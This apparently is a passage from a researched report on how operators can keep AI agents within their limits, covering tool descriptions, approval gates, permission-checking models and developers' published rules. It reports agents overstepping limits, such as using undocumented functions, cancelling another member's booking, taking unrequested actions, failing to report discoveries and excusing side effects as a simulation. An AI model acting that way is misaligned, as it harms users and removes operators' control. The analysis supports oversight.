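Qu and colleagues treat the result chiefly as a warning to people who design tests. They argue that when a prompt spells out the limits, an agent matches its actions to that text instead of working out the limits itself. A sentence that prevents most overreach is useful to an operator whatever the reason it works. But if the agent is only matching text, actions the sentence doesn't mention remain a problem, and an operator cannot name functions they don't know about.

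Operators can get around this by describing effects instead of functions. An operator has to know about export_to to write "do not use export_to", but "do not send sales data outside the company" also covers options nobody has noticed. Bird could have written "do not change anyone else's booking" without knowing how the gym's server worked.

Even clear rules don't always stop an agent from overstepping. When Opus 4.6 faced impossible tasks, Anthropic's ban on workarounds only about halved their use. Qu and colleagues found a much stronger effect with ordinary requests that an agent could apparently complete without overstepping. A prohibition may therefore work best when the agent has another way to finish, so operators should also tell it that reporting failure is acceptable.

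The Model Context Protocol also lets servers warn agents by attaching machine-readable hints about a tool's effects, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use these hints. Until there is good evidence that they do, operators should put important limits in the prompt and enforce them in software.

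### Approval before consequential actions

TechRepublic recommends approval gates, which pause the agent before a consequential action until someone approves it. Some evidence suggests that products with more pauses overreach less. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, summarises a comparison of four agent products and six models over about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which it classes as permissive, took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The products also differ in other ways, so the pauses may not explain the whole gap.

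Approving agents' actions takes people's time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's goals, for example by reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Permission policies had to deal with the 13 actions that involved spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something or reading private data. The other five ran automatically. If each of the 13 needed approval, a person supervising 20 such agents would face 260 requests a day.

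OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. Asking only about consequential actions is a sensible compromise, and it can catch undocumented functions if the harness examines what each call does. A harness that relies on the tool's description would classify make_report as harmless and would not request approval for the export.

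The approval request also needs to include what the action will do. A person asked to approve cancelReservation with a long identifier would probably agree, because it looks like a routine cancellation. The same person would answer differently if asked to approve removing another member from the waitlist.

Some products use another AI model to decide whether an agent's action is allowed. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes its personal agents, which combine rules written by the user with a separate check before the agent acts. Such checks depend heavily on the rules they receive. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that checkers approved most out-of-scope actions when they saw only the user's original request. Stronger models did not solve this, because the requests usually omitted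 the rules that put those actions out of scope. Checkers that were given the rules approved fewer bad actions and blocked fewer good ones, but still made errors.

The stated rules came from the answers the researchers used to score the checkers. An operator writing rules in advance would not have those answers and might see a smaller improvement. The result is still useful because clearer limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas just making a checker stricter usually reduces one and increases the other.

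### Asking agents to report what they find

Operators could also tell agents to report any unlisted function before using it. The operators could then decide whether the action lies in A and correct D for later sessions. This would add little burden beyond extra messages and some interruptions.

The evidence on whether agents report their discoveries unprompted is anecdotal and discouraging. Steinberger's agent explained its transcription method when he asked, Bird's agent reported the cancellation after making it, and none of OpenAI's agents alerted a person about Hugging Face. None of these operators is known to have given a standing instruction to report discoveries, so the cases do not show that such an instruction would fail. Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by planting an unlisted function and comparing how often agents report it with and without the instruction.

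An instruction such as "Tell me about anything unusual" leaves the agent to decide what counts as unusual, and the agent has no way to know which parts of the manual the operator has read. A more precise instruction would require the agent to report any use of a parameter, credential or endpoint that its tool descriptions do not mention. The agent should also stop before testing a suspected gap, since the test itself can cause harm.

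### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* required the user and the agent to share a clear understanding of which goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it should stop to ask. The agent had to stay within those limits even if exceeding them seemed to be in the user's interest. If it could not finish the task, it should tell the user and seek approval. Hacking and acquiring resources required explicit authorisation, and helper agents had to obey the same limits.

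These rules would have forbidden most of the shortcuts described so far, but they are hard to apply to undocumented functions, because two parties cannot share an understanding of a function that only one of them knows about. The document suggested recording the limits in a form with fields for permitted tools, constraints on those tools, maximum cost and a deadline. If an operator had listed make_report as a permitted tool and left the constraints blank, export_to would have fallen within the recorded limits. The agent would have had to rely on the separate instruction to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones.

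OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason: as models do more consequential work, they will meet cases that nobody's instructions cover, and should then judge what people intend while still accepting human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. Three of the differences he describes bear on undocumented functions:

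- The principle of controlling and communicating side effects moved from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which a user can override explicitly.
- A new passage tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly.
- Models must treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. This remains at the root level. The 2025 version contained a similar rule.

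Mowshowitz regrets the first change, though he reports that an AI model judged it to make no functional difference, given what users could already do. The default still protects an operator who says nothing about side effects. The passage on indirect action is the most relevant addition, because combining tools often lets an agent do indirectly what a single tool would not permit. The rule about simulations addresses the excuse that Mythos 5 gave in the AISI's tests, although a different company made that model.

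Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. The document applies to the general-access models, and Anthropic says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. An operator using a specialised model therefore cannot assume that every part of the document describes how that model should behave.

Both companies present these documents as statements of intent. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only actual use can show how closely they follow it. An operator can use the documents to judge whether an agent has misbehaved, but must enforce important limits through permissions and server checks.
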